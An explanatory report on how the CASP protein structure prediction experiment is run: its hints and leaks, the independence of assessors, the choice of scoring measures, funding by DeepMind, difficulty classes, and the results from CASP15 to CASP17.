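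The organisers can also limit the question to what is still unknown. The last regular target of CASP14, H1103, was a probable complex of a coronavirus protein and a human protein. The PDB already contained structures of both, so the organisers asked entrants only how the two fit together.

### Hints in the target's description

The information released with a sequence can also help entrants. CASP asks laboratories for the protein's name, the organism it comes from, the experimental method, any known ligands and the number of copies of each chain. Before CASP16, the organisers released every complex with its experimentally verified number of copies. An entrant who knows that a protein forms a group of three does not have to consider pairs or groups of four. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* notes that biologists usually do not know this number beforehand. CASP16 withheld it for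 the first two weeks for selected complexes, and CASP17 extended the practice to all protein targets.

Other hints are more specific. During CASP14 the organisers learned that the structure of T1080 would contain only 133 of the 922 amino acids in the published sequence, and they told entrants which ones. This saved a lot of computing, but it also revealed which part of the protein the laboratory had resolved. For three related targets in CASP15, all protein kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins), the organisers announced that the experiments had found two or three shapes of each. Entrants could then use their five submissions to cover several shapes, which someone studying a new protein might not think to do.

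Everyone receives the same hints, so they probably have little effect on the ranking. But they can make a method look better than it would be on a protein when a biologist knows only its sequence.

### Sharing server predictions

CASP deliberately shows some entrants the predictions of others. Once the servers' deadline for a target passes, the organisers post the server predictions on the website, and human groups can use them until their own deadline. In CASP7, human groups usually started from these predictions.

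The organisers have since added results from well-known programs. In CASP15 they posted predictions from AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold, a similar program from David Baker's group, two hours after the server deadline. In CASP16 they did the same with ColabFold, a widely used program based on AlphaFold2. CASP17 offered large sets of predictions from MassiveFold, which runs AlphaFold-like programs many times. Many groups lacked the computing power to do this themselves.

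Posting the server predictions gives small groups a reasonable starting point and gives assessors a baseline for human work. If a human group cannot improve on the posted predictions, its expertise has added little. Servers have to finish before the organisers post anything, so they cannot use the posted predictions for the same target. A server's score is therefore better evidence of how well a program works than a human group's score is, although some servers combine the output of several programs.

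Target T1100 in CASP14, a membrane receptor from a microbe, shows how much human groups may rely on a server. According to Lupas and colleagues, 12 of the 20 highest-ranking groups submitted coordinates from tFold, a public server run by the Chinese company Tencent, as their best answer, a few with small changes. One of the 12 was tFold itself. If the other eight groups all worked separately, the top 20 contained only nine independent predictions.

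The 11 other groups broke no rule. They could have taken the prediction from CASP's website or asked the public server for it, and choosing it from many candidates also takes some skill. But their high rankings on this target are almost no evidence of how good their own methods are, and counting 20 separate successes would overestimate how many methods could predict the protein's structure.

The CASP16 organisers tried to separate the effect of a group's program from the effect of its input. Programs like AlphaFold2 work from an alignment, a list of related sequences from other organisms, and a better alignment can make an ordinary program look like a good one. The organisers therefore asked human groups that use alignments to submit a sixth structure for each target, made with the alignment ColabFold had produced. Differences between these extra predictions would come mostly from the programs.

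The usual limit of five structures per target stops entrants from covering too many possibilities. If the quality of a group's predictions varies randomly, following a normal distribution, the best of five will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations better than the group's typical prediction. A team that entered under five names could submit 25, and the best of those would on average be about 2.0 standard deviations better. CASP also asks each group to mark the structure it considers best, without knowing the answer, and assessors give that one the most weight.

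To prevent multiple entries, CASP's *Registration Instructions* generally limit each person to one human group and one server group. A team with two different methods can ask to register another group, and the organisers cancel any extra registration they have not approved. Assessors and organisers check again later and can disqualify additional groups that show no valid difference in method.

### Private help and undetected cheating

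A crystallographer can still send an unpublished structure to a friend who predicts structures. CASP asks laboratories to keep their results confidential, but it cannot see private messages. For a 2021 target, RNA-Puzzles required the head of each participating laboratory to send a statement agreeing to use the sequence only for prediction and not to share it outside the group. This protects the laboratory that supplied the target, whereas CASP posts its sequences on a public page. Neither CASP's request nor the RNA-Puzzles statement would expose someone who lied. In CASP16, the assessors knew that group 338 had experimental data on an RNA target because the group told them.

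An entrant with a leaked structure could shift its atoms slightly and submit it before the deadline as one of five predictions. The submission would have a valid number and date, and on a single target it would look like a good prediction. But in a round with 90 targets, raising the score on one from 50 to 90 would increase the entrant's average by less than half a point.

A cheat would need many structures to gain a large lead. The 65 targets released in CASP14 came from 39 laboratory groups in 15 countries, and according to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* (2026), 56 groups in 15 countries suggested the 103 structures for that round. Most of these laboratories could reveal only one or two answers. CASP7 was more exposed to leaks because four structural genomics centres supplied most of its targets, with more than 20 sequences from each.

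However, many of the structures are also stored together. The PDB keeps the entries it is withholding for CASP, and the Prediction Center collects coordinates for the assessment, some of which arrive early. The organisers already had the coordinates of the CASP14 polymerase when they released its parts for prediction, and had studied them with the assessors to decide where to divide it. A dishonest insider, or an intruder in either computer system, could obtain many answers at once, and the submission dates would not reveal it.

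The checks could miss other kinds of cheating. The rules forbid human intervention in server predictions, but the organisers receive only the finished structure and cannot see whether a person changed it during the 72 hours. Two human groups could secretly exchange predictions, and identical coordinates would not prove it, because both might have copied the same posted server result. A company might train its program on private structures of proteins related to the targets. This might not break a rule, since human groups may combine any knowledge with any program, but it would make the program look better than readers would expect from its published description.

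AlphaFold2's results at CASP14 led one assessor to raise the possibility of cheating. Accession numbers and deadlines could not settle the question, so the assessors turned to T1100, a target whose structure nobody had yet solved.

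## Organisers, entrants and independent assessors

The assessor who raised the possibility of cheating at CASP14 had not entered the round or helped organise it. CASP's rules are meant to make this separation of roles normal. An evaluation is independent if nobody who stands to gain from a particular result controls the steps that lead to it. CASP tries to achieve this by dividing the work. Outside laboratories supply the targets, the Prediction Center at the University of California, Davis, handles the data, entrants predict, assessors judge, and a journal publishes the findings after peer review.

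| People kept apart | Conflict of interest this removes |
|---|---|
| Laboratories and entrants | Someone who had solved a structure could copy it, or could interpret unclear data so that the reference structure matched a prediction. |
| Entrants and the Prediction Center | Someone who kept the only record of their own predictions could backdate them or drop the bad ones. |
| Entrants and assessors | Someone judging their own method, or a close rival's, would gain from the verdict. |
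| Organisers and assessors | Organisers want their experiment to show progress and might see more of it than there is. |
| Authors and referees | Entrants and assessors could overstate their findings if nobody else had to approve the papers. |

Looking back over CASP's first 12 years, Moult and colleagues wrote that it was hard to know how much of the field's progress would have happened anyway, but acknowledged that as organisers they would "like to think" CASP had driven some of it. They say that outside assessors keep the organisers' biases out of the results.

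The field is small, and people change roles between rounds. Neil Clarke entered CASP1 with a threading program and was an assessor in CASP7. Torsten Schwede, another CASP7 assessor, is now one of the five organisers. Schwede also worked on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark for protein–ligand programs, with Janani Durairaj, whom CASP appointed to assess ligand predictions in CASP17. Jerome Eberhardt helped lead the ligand assessment in CASP16 and is an author of AutoDock Vina 1.2.0, a version of the conventional docking program that the assessment used for comparison. Vina did worse than AlphaFold 3, so the comparison shows no sign of favouritism.

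The roles of organiser and assessor also overlap. Andriy Kryshtafovych, an organiser at the Prediction Center, co-wrote at least four of the assessors' papers on CASP14. CASP's rule is that assessors may not enter the parts of the round that they judge. A stricter rule, excluding anyone who has built a method or worked with the organisers, would avoid such overlaps, but few of the remaining candidates would be able to explain why a prediction went wrong.

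Entrants also have some say in the rules. At each conference they meet to vote on CASP policy, mainly on large changes to the experiment. They could vote for rules that suit them, but they are rivals with different methods, so a rule that helps one group will usually hurt another.

### Group numbers instead of names

CASP appoints assessors separately for each category. In CASP17, for example, Ronan Keegan of the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in Britain assessed difficult proteins and complexes, while a team from Poland and France assessed RNA. CASP forbids entrants to contact assessors directly, so they send questions to the organisers.

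Assessors also see only group numbers, so they do not know whose predictions they are judging. In CASP7 they met after the season to present their results to one another and to the organisers, and only then learned who the groups were. Moult and colleagues describe this as the usual practice and say it is meant to avoid bias in the rankings.

Hiding predictors' names matters most when assessors judge structures by eye. In CASP7, the assessors for targets without templates found the GDT_TS score good enough for drawing up a shortlist, but they had to rank the shortlisted predictions by inspecting the structures. An assessor comparing two half-correct folds might unconsciously favour the one from a famous laboratory.

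Hiding group names from assessors offers less protection when one group is far ahead. At CASP14 only group 427 consistently came close to experimental accuracy, and an assessor could probably have guessed that it was DeepMind, which had won the previous round. Assessors also learn the names after ranking the groups but before writing the papers that explain the rankings.

### Randy Read's test

The advantage of bringing in outside assessors was clear in CASP7. Randy Read, a crystallographer, assessed a new category for targets with templates so good that predictions might rival experimental structures. Because most of the good predictions for such a target have similar scores, Read added a practical test of whether a crystallographer could use the prediction to solve the target's crystal structure.

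The test relies on molecular replacement. When X-rays pass through a crystal, a detector records the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, which is how far its wave is shifted relative to the others. Calculating the positions of the atoms requires both. In molecular replacement, a program takes a structure that is probably similar to the unknown one and tries it in different orientations and positions until the pattern it would produce resembles the measured one. The program then combines phases calculated from this starting structure with the measured strengths to produce a map of electron density. If the starting structure was close enough, the map shows features of the real protein that the starting structure lacked, and the crystallographer can build the rest. If it was too far off, the search finds no convincing position and the crystal remains unsolved.

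Unlike GDT_TS, Read's test may give no credit to a prediction that is only partly correct, because the correct part must be large and accurate enough to produce useful phases. The test also uses the crystallographer's measurements, so a mistake in interpreting them affects it less than it would affect a score based entirely on the reference structure.

Moult and colleagues concluded from CASP7 and other work that the best predictions should make molecular replacement possible for many more crystals. Fourteen years later, laboratories used CASP14 predictions to solve three difficult targets by molecular replacement, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. This test has a large gap because it needs a crystal. Crystallography produced 42 of the 52 experimental structures in CASP14 but only 48 of the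 101 targets in CASP16, where electron microscopy produced slightly more than crystallography.

Other CASP7 assessors also introduced new measures. Schwede scored how well predictions reproduced the hydrogen bonds in the reference structure and compared each prediction with the best single template. By this comparison, many predictions were better than people had thought.

### Choosing the measure after seeing the data

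Readers would distrust a medical trial if the researchers chose the main measure of success after seeing the results, and the same objection can be made to the assessors' freedom to choose criteria. Clarke changed the criteria for contact prediction, in which programs predict which amino acids lie close together in the folded protein, and Moult and colleagues acknowledge that the change affected how useful the methods appeared.

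An assessor's freedom to choose measures could matter most when groups are closely matched. Suppose that two groups are equally good, and that an assessor scores them on five unrelated measures. One group will lead on all five only about once in 16 cases. In the other 15, the assessor could put either group first by choosing a measure that favours it. Now suppose that one group is so much better that its rival would beat it on a given measure only about once in 740 cases. The chance that any of the five measures reverses the order is then below 1 per cent. Real measures of accuracy overlap heavily, which gives an assessor less scope to change the order in both cases.

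Assessors who know only group numbers cannot easily use this freedom to help a friend, but they can favour a type of method, perhaps unintentionally. A score based on hydrogen bonds, for instance, rewards programs that take fine chemical detail into account.

CASP's main protection is that readers can compare any new measure with the standard scores and, where possible, with the previous round's criteria. They can also follow a measure over many rounds. The accuracy of the most confident contact predictions stayed at around 20 per cent from 2000 to 2014, then rose to almost 50 per cent in 2016 and around 70 per cent in 2018. Readers could hardly have seen either the plateau or the rise if assessors had reported only their own new measure each time.

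CASP publishes all the predictions and numerical results, so anyone who disagrees with an assessor's choice of measure can try another. In CASP16, two separate teams assessed the RNA predictions, one led by Rhiju Das and Rachael Kretsch and the other by Eric Westhof, whose team used the methods of RNA-Puzzles. CASP and its sister experiment CAPRI, which tests predictions of how proteins bind to one another, both assess protein complexes. When two teams using different measures agree, their result probably does not depend on the choice of measure.

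CASP (2026) required laboratories to deliver their data by 1 September but allowed them to keep it confidential after the assessment. Until a confidential structure becomes public, outsiders can see the predictions and scores but cannot recompute the scores.

Keeping the old measures would also be risky. CASP has long tested programs that estimate the accuracy of other groups' predictions, and by CASP14 the measures used to judge these programs had been stable for some time. On these measures, the best programs seemed useful, typically choosing a prediction within about 10 GDT_TS points of the best one available. In 2020, the CASP community predicted the structures of ten coronavirus proteins that no laboratory had solved and used such programs to choose among the results. The programs disagreed widely. When laboratories later solved two of the structures, AlphaFold's predictions were by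 far the most accurate, but only one program had ranked an AlphaFold prediction first, and only for one protein.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. AlphaFold's structures may have unusual properties that the programs handle badly, and they were so much better than the rest that any method relying on agreement among predictions would have failed to select them. The researchers conclude that CASP should reconsider how it tests these programs. The problem would be much harder to correct if assessors had to repeat the old analysis every time.

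Entrants, too, can choose which measures to cite when they announce results. According to Mao and Yang, the team from Nankai University and the supercomputer centre in Tianjin listed eleven first places in CASP17. These include separate rankings for the first stage of prediction and for both stages together, and one that counts only servers. A team that had come first in only one of these rankings could also have announced that it had won, though a team with eleven first places has clearly done well.

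### Groups that stay away

Entry to CASP is voluntary and open to anyone. According to CASP, 186 of the 269 registered groups had submitted at least one prediction by the middle of CASP17. The 103 groups that had predicted RNA structures had covered an average of about 19 of the 35 RNA targets, although some targets were probably still open. A group that skips the targets it finds hard will have an inflated average score unless the assessors penalise the missing predictions.

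Methods that never enter leave a more serious gap. DeepMind came first in CASP13 in 2018 and CASP14 in 2020, but did not enter CASP15 in 2022 or CASP16 in 2024. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, reached CASP16 only because Arne Elofsson's group, which is not connected with DeepMind, ran the targets through DeepMind's public web server. In *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Elofsson compares the server's automatic results with predictions in which the group intervened by hand, mainly for large targets, and reports that the manual work brought no significant improvement.

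When an outsider enters a program in CASP, the result is a fair test of what an ordinary user could get from it, but may not show the best the program can do. Elofsson found that AlphaFold 3 did slightly better on protein complexes than methods based on AlphaFold2, but the difference disappeared when a group ran AlphaFold2 a very large number of times and chose among the results. DeepMind's engineers might similarly have got better results from AlphaFold 3 than outsiders could through the web server.

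Companies have good reasons to enter once and then stop. Moult said in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* (August 2026) that DeepMind had chosen the problem because it could find out "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded, and prove this to itself as well as to the world. After CASP14 it had its answer, and entering again would have risked an embarrassing defeat for little gain. By the summer of 2026, DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team.

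Isomorphic's next system has no public version for outsiders to enter. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the drug design engine, IsoDDE, in February and said that it more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard benchmark of unfamiliar protein–ligand complexes. The 27-page technical report gives little idea of how IsoDDE works. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called it a major advance in Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI*, but said that "we know nothing of the details". Other researchers disagreed about whether private data from drug companies explained the results. Isomorphic also said that it had several versions, some built for its partners with different data.

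In *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, the researcher who blogs as amorehead finds the results compelling but argues that closed releases damage a field that depends on third parties checking reported results. A blind CASP round could do much of that checking without making Isomorphic explain its method, because CASP scores predicted structures and does not need the program. But only Isomorphic can submit IsoDDE's predictions, and CASP cannot make it do so.

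The top score in a CASP round is the best result among the entrants, which may be lower than the best anyone could achieve by an unknown amount. The results also don't show why a method is missing. Its developers might have tested it privately and found it weak, or it might be strong and they prefer to keep it secret. If developers mostly enter when they expect to do well, the results will make the typical method look better than it is.

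Groups that enter CASP take a risk, because it publishes their failures alongside their successes. A developer who relies only on a retrospective benchmark can run it privately and then choose whether to publish the results.

### Describing the methods

Entrants must submit abstracts describing their methods. In the CASP book of abstracts for the 2024 round, these are typically two or three pages long, which is enough to say which programs a group combined and roughly how, but rarely enough to reproduce the method. The organisers expect conference talks to be as detailed as a published paper. DeepMind gave less detail than that at CASP14, which led to a dispute.

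CASP does not require entrants to release their code or data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that, in practice, it cannot insist on this. If CASP required code, some companies would stay out, and the organisers would learn nothing about their methods, not even how well they work. Secrecy does little harm to the blind test itself, because entrants still make their predictions without access to the answers. But without the code, other researchers cannot confirm that the described method produced the predictions, find out which part of it mattered, or run it on their own proteins.

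The organisers think that delays in disclosure may do less harm than people feared. DeepMind published the full details of the first AlphaFold many months after CASP13 and did not release the code. Even so, by CASP14 several groups had substantially exceeded its CASP13 performance, and public servers roughly matched it. Nobody knows how much faster other groups would have progressed with the code. DeepMind had also built the first AlphaFold on ideas from the CASP community, so other groups already knew much of what they needed.

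Other researchers can apply pressure that CASP cannot. DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without its code. More than 1,050 scientists endorsed *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024), an open letter to the journal. After more than 500 had signed, the developers announced that they would release the program for academic use within six months. They did so later that year, after the CASP16 prediction season.

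CASP's incentives also discourage full accounts of methods. It invites the most accurate groups to speak, and Moult and colleagues recognise that the experiment draws attention to results at the expense of methods. CASP6 set aside a day for promising methods that had not yet produced good results. Most people did not consider it a success, and CASP7 dropped it. One entrant complained, "I don't come to CASP to listen to talks about things that don't work". As a result, the abstracts and published predictions may be the only record of an approach that failed, and a two-page abstract seldom explains why it failed.

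### Who pays for CASP

For most of its recent history, CASP's central operation has depended on one grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The public grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2023), lists $638,990 for that year and Krzysztof Fidelis, one of CASP's founders, as principal investigator. The 2024 record lists the same amount.

The money supports the Prediction Center, including the software it writes and its work with the assessors. At that rate, a two-year round costs NIH about $1.3 million, or roughly $10 for each of the 128,000 submissions in CASP16. Most of the cost of CASP falls on the laboratories that determine the structures and on the entrants, who pay for their own computing and salaries. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that CASP depends on the generosity of the laboratories, the assessors and the entrants.

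This arrangement was inexpensive, but its funding was insecure. The NIH grant's project period ended on 31 May 2025. According to press reports that year, DeepMind was going to fund CASP as the NIH money ran out. CASP17 went ahead in 2026, but how much of it DeepMind paid for is unclear. In the October 2025 overview of CASP16, Kryshtafovych credited only the NIH grant, which was still running when that round took place. The footer of CASP's web pages for the 2026 round still names NIGMS as the sponsor, but it could be out of date.

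### A past winner as funder

DeepMind has an interest in what CASP finds because its fame in biology comes from its CASP14 result and its sister company sells access to related technology. NIH has no competing program, although it funds many of the academic groups that enter. A gift from DeepMind could compromise CASP's independence in several ways, some more likely than others.

An organiser who wanted to please DeepMind would find it hard to tamper with the scores, because the assessors do not work for CASP and anyone can download the predictions and score them again. Leaking the answers to DeepMind would be easier, since the Prediction Center holds some coordinates before the deadline. This would matter only if DeepMind or Isomorphic entered a round that DeepMind had paid for. A company that pays for a test should not enter it, or should at least agree in advance to extra checks, such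 as having a separate institution hold the reference structures.

Influence over what the organisers say would be much harder to detect. In 2021 Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote plainly that DeepMind's disclosure had fallen short of what CASP expects. Organisers who need DeepMind's money for the next round might soften such a sentence without being asked. A single payment creates less of this pressure than a grant that the company can renew or withdraw, and sharing the cost among several companies and public agencies would reduce it further.

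DeepMind has also been represented on CASP's scientific advisory board. The CASP17 list includes John Jumper, who led the development of AlphaFold2, and gives his affiliation as DeepMind, though he announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. The board also includes David Baker and Minkyung Baek, who developed the rival program RoseTTAFold. A board of experts in structure prediction will inevitably include competitors, and it is safer to have several of them than to have one advise alone.

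So far there is little sign that the money has made the organisers friendlier to DeepMind's technology. The CASP17 website calls immune complexes "a major failure area for current deep learning methods" and says that the CASP16 results suggest a plateau in performance. It advises laboratories offering targets that a protein AlphaFold 3 can predict well is probably too easy, and that CASP wants proteins the model predicts poorly.

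Yet the rule also shows that influence would be easiest to hide in the choice of targets. If organisers choose targets because AlphaFold 3 fails on them, almost any newer program will look better by comparison, including one from DeepMind or Isomorphic. This bias could arise without anyone intending it. Outsiders can check every score in a round, but that would not reveal the bias, because it comes from the choice of targets and they cannot see which ones the organisers turned down.

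## Categories and the choice of targets

The choice of targets also affects what an average score means, because the mix of easy and hard targets changes from round to round. A program that averages 90 on easy targets and 40 on hard ones would average 75 overall in a round with 70 easy targets and 30 hard ones. In a later round with 40 easy targets and 60 hard ones, the same program would average 60 and seem to have become much worse.

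CASP's mix of targets has changed since CASP14 in 2020, which had no RNA category. By the middle of CASP17, according to CASP, the organisers had released 35 RNA targets and 31 proteins and protein complexes. Programs do much worse on RNA than on proteins, so a single average over all targets would make it look as if the field had gone backwards. CASP avoids this by reporting each category separately, and until CASP14 it also sorted single proteins by difficulty.

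### Evaluation units

Before assessors sort proteins into categories, they decide what to score as one item. Many proteins consist of several domains, compact parts that fold more or less independently. Suppose a program predicts each of two equal-sized domains with a GDT_TS of 90 but gets the angle between them badly wrong. The scoring software moves the predicted chain as a rigid whole, so it can fit only one domain at a time, and the whole chain scores about 45. If the assessors split the protein into two evaluation units, each unit scores 90.

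CASP14 received 52 experimental structures in time for the assessment, and the organisers divided them into 68 single-chain targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe how these became 96 evaluation units. CASP first split the targets into domains, based on their relationship to known proteins and whether each part held together as a structure. It then compared how well entrants had predicted the domains separately and combined, and regrouped them accordingly. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar procedure. The assessors used four programs to find domains, and kept neighbouring domains together if most groups had predicted their relative orientation correctly. This divided 42 targets into 74 evaluation units.

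Without weighting, a protein with four units would count four times as much as a protein with one, so Yuan and colleagues gave each unit a weight of 1/N, where N is the number of units in its target. This mattered in CASP16 because the two targets with the most units had similar structures.

Splitting a protein where most groups got the orientation of its domains wrong also takes credit away from a group that got it right. CASP14 made up for this by assessing domain interactions separately in ten targets. In CASP16 the loss was probably small, because Kryshtafovych reports that all but two of the boundaries between units were probably flexible. At a flexible boundary, the experimental structure may show only one of several orientations that the protein adopts.

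### Difficulty classes

CASP14 assigned each evaluation unit to one of four classes, based on how similar its sequence and structure were to those of proteins with experimentally determined structures. The classes ranged from template-based modelling (TBM) to free modelling (FM), which means prediction without a template.

| Class | What was already known |
|---|---|
| TBM-easy | A related structure that entrants could use as a template in a straightforward way |
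| TBM-hard | A related structure that was harder to use as a template |
| FM/TBM | Only remotely similar structures |
| FM | No detectable relative of known structure |

The classes are based on what was known about a protein's relatives, so a group's results do not affect them. For most of CASP's history, they also corresponded to differences in accuracy, which fell sharply when there was no template. But lower scores in the FM class may be partly due to the reference structures. In CASP14, 90 per cent of TBM-easy targets had reference structures from higher-resolution X-ray data, whereas most FM targets had less precise ones.

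Assessors could instead call a target hard if entrants did badly on it, but this would distort comparisons between groups. Suppose groups A and B are equally good, and each correctly predicts a random 70 of 100 targets. If an assessor labels as hard the 30 targets that A missed, A succeeds on none of the hard targets and B on about 70 per cent of them. Basing the label on the average score of many groups weakens this effect, since no single group then decides the label. But it would still hide progress between rounds, because the hard targets would always be the ones with low scores, however good the methods became.

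AlphaFold2 did almost as well without templates as with them, which made the four classes much less useful. CASP15 was the first round to assess all single chains together, according to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023). In CASP16, Yuan and colleagues found no significant correlation between template availability and accuracy.

To see which groups did well on difficult targets, the assessors took, for each unit, the GDT_TS that only the top 5 per cent of predictions exceeded and plotted it against the unit's size. They then drew a line by hand and counted the units below it as difficult. Because this method selects units by how well they were predicted, the groups that did relatively well on them, including Wallner and CSSB-Human, may owe part of their lead to the selection. The method is better suited to finding what current programs get wrong. One difficult unit was a shortened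 piece of a viral protein. The piece folds back on itself in the experimental structure, but most programs predicted a long, extended helix, probably because they are insensitive to the effect of cutting a protein short.

### Opening and closing categories

CASP closes a category when the problem is largely solved or when the question no longer makes sense. After CASP14 it dropped contact prediction, refinement, and the category for programs that estimate the accuracy of other groups' single-chain predictions.

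Contact prediction had been a category since 1996. Contacts were useful mainly as an intermediate step that helped entrants work out the shape of the chain. Accuracy rose sharply in 2016 and 2018 but did not improve further in CASP14. By then, AlphaFold2 was producing atomic coordinates directly, so a separate list of contacts was a poor guide to the quality of the final structure.

CASP introduced the refinement category in 2008 because the organisers thought, wrongly, that methods based on sequences and known structures would never reach atomic accuracy by themselves. Entrants started from a fairly good predicted structure and tried to improve it, often by simulating the forces between its atoms. In CASP14 only four methods improved the starting structures on average, and none improved much more than half of them. None of the refined structures was as accurate as AlphaFold2's predictions.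 Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that progress in refinement may have been hidden because prediction programs increasingly included a refinement step, which left less to correct.

CASP15 introduced pilot categories for RNA, small molecules bound to proteins, and ensembles, in which a molecule takes several shapes. In CASP17 the organisers added a category for immune complexes, such as an antibody bound to its target. They also replaced the general category for single proteins and complexes with one for difficult cases, namely membrane proteins, proteins with little evolutionary information, and assemblies of more than 1,000 amino acids.

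The evidence that large proteins are difficult to predict is stronger than the evidence for membrane proteins. In CASP16, no prediction reached a GDT_TS of 90 for 21 evaluation units, and 18 of these came from proteins of at least 500 amino acids. Kryshtafovych reports that programs predicted membrane proteins as accurately as other proteins over the last three rounds. Because those rounds included only 15 membrane protein units, the organisers have some reason to collect more, but there is little evidence yet that they are difficult.

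Categories also depend on the data that outside laboratories and companies can supply. CASP14 left out predictions assisted by experimental data because the COVID-19 pandemic had closed most of the laboratories that would have produced the data. CASP16 obtained ligand data from drug companies for the first time, with 208 complexes from Roche and 20 from Idorsia.

### Results from CASP15 to CASP17

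Predictions of protein complexes improved greatly between CASP14 and CASP15, after DeepMind released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold2 trained on complexes. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) counts a complex as successfully predicted if at least one submission scored above 0.5 on each of four measures. By this standard, the success rate rose from 31 per cent in CASP14 to 90 per cent (37 of 41 targets) in CASP15. Gains were smaller in CASP16, and results differed widely between categories.

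| CASP16 category | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | 42, cut into 74 units | The best predictions had the correct fold for every unit |
| Protein complexes | 40 | Leading groups predicted slightly more than half accurately |
| Antibodies and nanobodies (included in the 40) | 8 | The best group's first choice was acceptable for 5 |
| Protein–ligand complexes | 228 | AlphaFold 3 had a median error of just over 1 Å |
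| Molecules with several distinct shapes | 10 | The assessors counted 5 partial successes |

Nucleic acid predictions were mostly poor when no template existed.

Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, writes that progress on complexes seems to have stalled, while the assessors, Zhang and colleagues, see moderate progress. The assessors used DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a predicted interface between chains matches the real one. Excluding antibodies and fibres, the best group's average rose from 0.55 in CASP15 to 0.59 in CASP16. The average for ColabFold, which they used to gauge the difficulty of the targets, rose by the same amount, from 0.43 to 0.47, which suggests that the targets were easier. But ColabFold also had a newer version of AlphaFold-Multimer and newer databases, so treating its whole gain as a change in difficulty may understate the field's progress.

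Zhang and colleagues then matched CASP16 targets with CASP15 targets on which ColabFold had done about equally well. The best predictions averaged 0.67 in CASP15 and 0.72 in CASP16, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). In a second analysis, repeated samples of CASP15 targets of similar difficulty seldom scored as well as the CASP16 targets. Predictions probably improved slightly, and some of the improvement may have come from groups generating more candidate structures.

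The antibody targets were much harder in CASP16 than in CASP15, so comparing raw averages would have been misleading. The best group's average DockQ fell only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.47, but ColabFold's fell from 0.21 to 0.05. Wallner and Zheng, two groups that had led in CASP15, entered improved versions of their methods. Each had acceptable predictions for five of the eight targets in CASP15, but for only one and two respectively in CASP16. The new leader, kozakovvajda, had five. It used AlphaFold to predict the separate proteins and a physics-based program to try billions of ways of fitting them together, then refined the most promising results. The assessors also ran AlphaFold 3, generating 5,000 structures for each target and selecting among them by the program's own confidence score. AlphaFold 3's average DockQ was about 0.27.

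Programs like AlphaFold have difficulty predicting how an antibody binds its target because they rely partly on traces of evolution. When two proteins have evolved together, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, which helps show where they touch. An antibody and its target have no such shared history. Scoring is also complicated because an antibody is itself made of two chains that programs can fit together easily. A prediction with the antibody in the wrong place could still score well if the contact between those chains counted, so the assessors counted only the contact between the antibody and its target.

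Even within this narrow category, difficulty is hard to predict. CASP16 included three antibodies that bind the same part of a respiratory virus. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that the best predictions for two of them scored about 0.87 for contacts at the interface, on a scale from 0 to 1, but no prediction for the third scored above 0.625. The third had a similar contact area and the shortest of the loops that usually make antibodies hard to predict. The laboratory that solved all three structures could not explain why predictions for the third were worse.

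Researchers who develop prediction methods usually count an error below 2.5 Å in a ligand's position as a success, and by that standard AlphaFold 3 did well. But Kryshtafovych argues that chemists choosing which compound to make next would probably want an error below 1 Å, which AlphaFold 3 achieved for only about half the complexes. Predictions of how strongly the ligands bind were worse. Their rank correlation with the measured values (Kendall's tau) was only 0.42, which means they put about 71 of every 100 pairs of ligands in the right order, while guessing would get 50. Giving entrants the experimental structures did not improve these predictions.

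Mao and Yang report the CASP17 results as rankings, without scores. The Tianjin team ranked first in categories including predicting the composition of complexes and predicting immune complexes. The rankings do not show whether predictions of immune complexes have improved since CASP16, because a group can come first with poor predictions if everyone else's are worse.

### Complexes with and without their composition

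In Phase 0, CASP16 released 28 of its 40 complexes without their stoichiometry, the number of copies of each chain, which tested what a biologist could find out from the sequences alone. Phase 1 gave entrants the stoichiometry and tested how well they could then assemble the complex. Phase 2 added about 8,000 structures generated by MassiveFold for most targets and was meant to test how well entrants could choose among them.

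The best groups predicted the stoichiometry correctly for over 70 per cent of the Phase 0 targets, but most of these complexes were simple. Many consisted of one copy each of two proteins, which is a good guess because it is very common in the PDB. For two such targets, the closest known structure had two copies of each protein, and many groups wrongly predicted that arrangement.

Phase 0 also required a new scoring method. The standard software matches each chain in the reference structure to the best chain in the prediction and ignores any left over. For a complex of two chains, an entrant could therefore include several copies of the pair, each arranged differently, and receive the score of the best one. Zhang and colleagues compared the interfaces from reference to prediction and from prediction to reference, then kept the lower of the two averages, so extra wrong interfaces reduced the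 score.

More than half of the 22 leading groups improved their average DockQ by over 0.05 between Phase 0 and Phase 1. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* advises biologists to measure the stoichiometry in the laboratory when they can. For one CASP16 target, a bacterial enzyme with six copies of its chain, the Kihara laboratory's first choice in Phase 0 had 12. Once the group knew the correct number, it also predicted the shape of the individual chain correctly.

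Knowing the stoichiometry accounted for only part of the gain between the phases, because entrants also had more time. AlphaFold 3 was then available only through a website that allowed 20 jobs a day per account, so the extra time let entrants generate more structures with it. A team called MULTICOM also greatly improved its prediction of a fibre from a virus that infects bacteria, even though the fibre's stoichiometry of three copies was easy to guess. The improvement came from noticing that such fibres are usually straight and predicting this one in overlapping pieces to stop the program from bending it. To measure the effect of stoichiometry alone, the organisers would need a second set of entrants who received the extra time but not the information.

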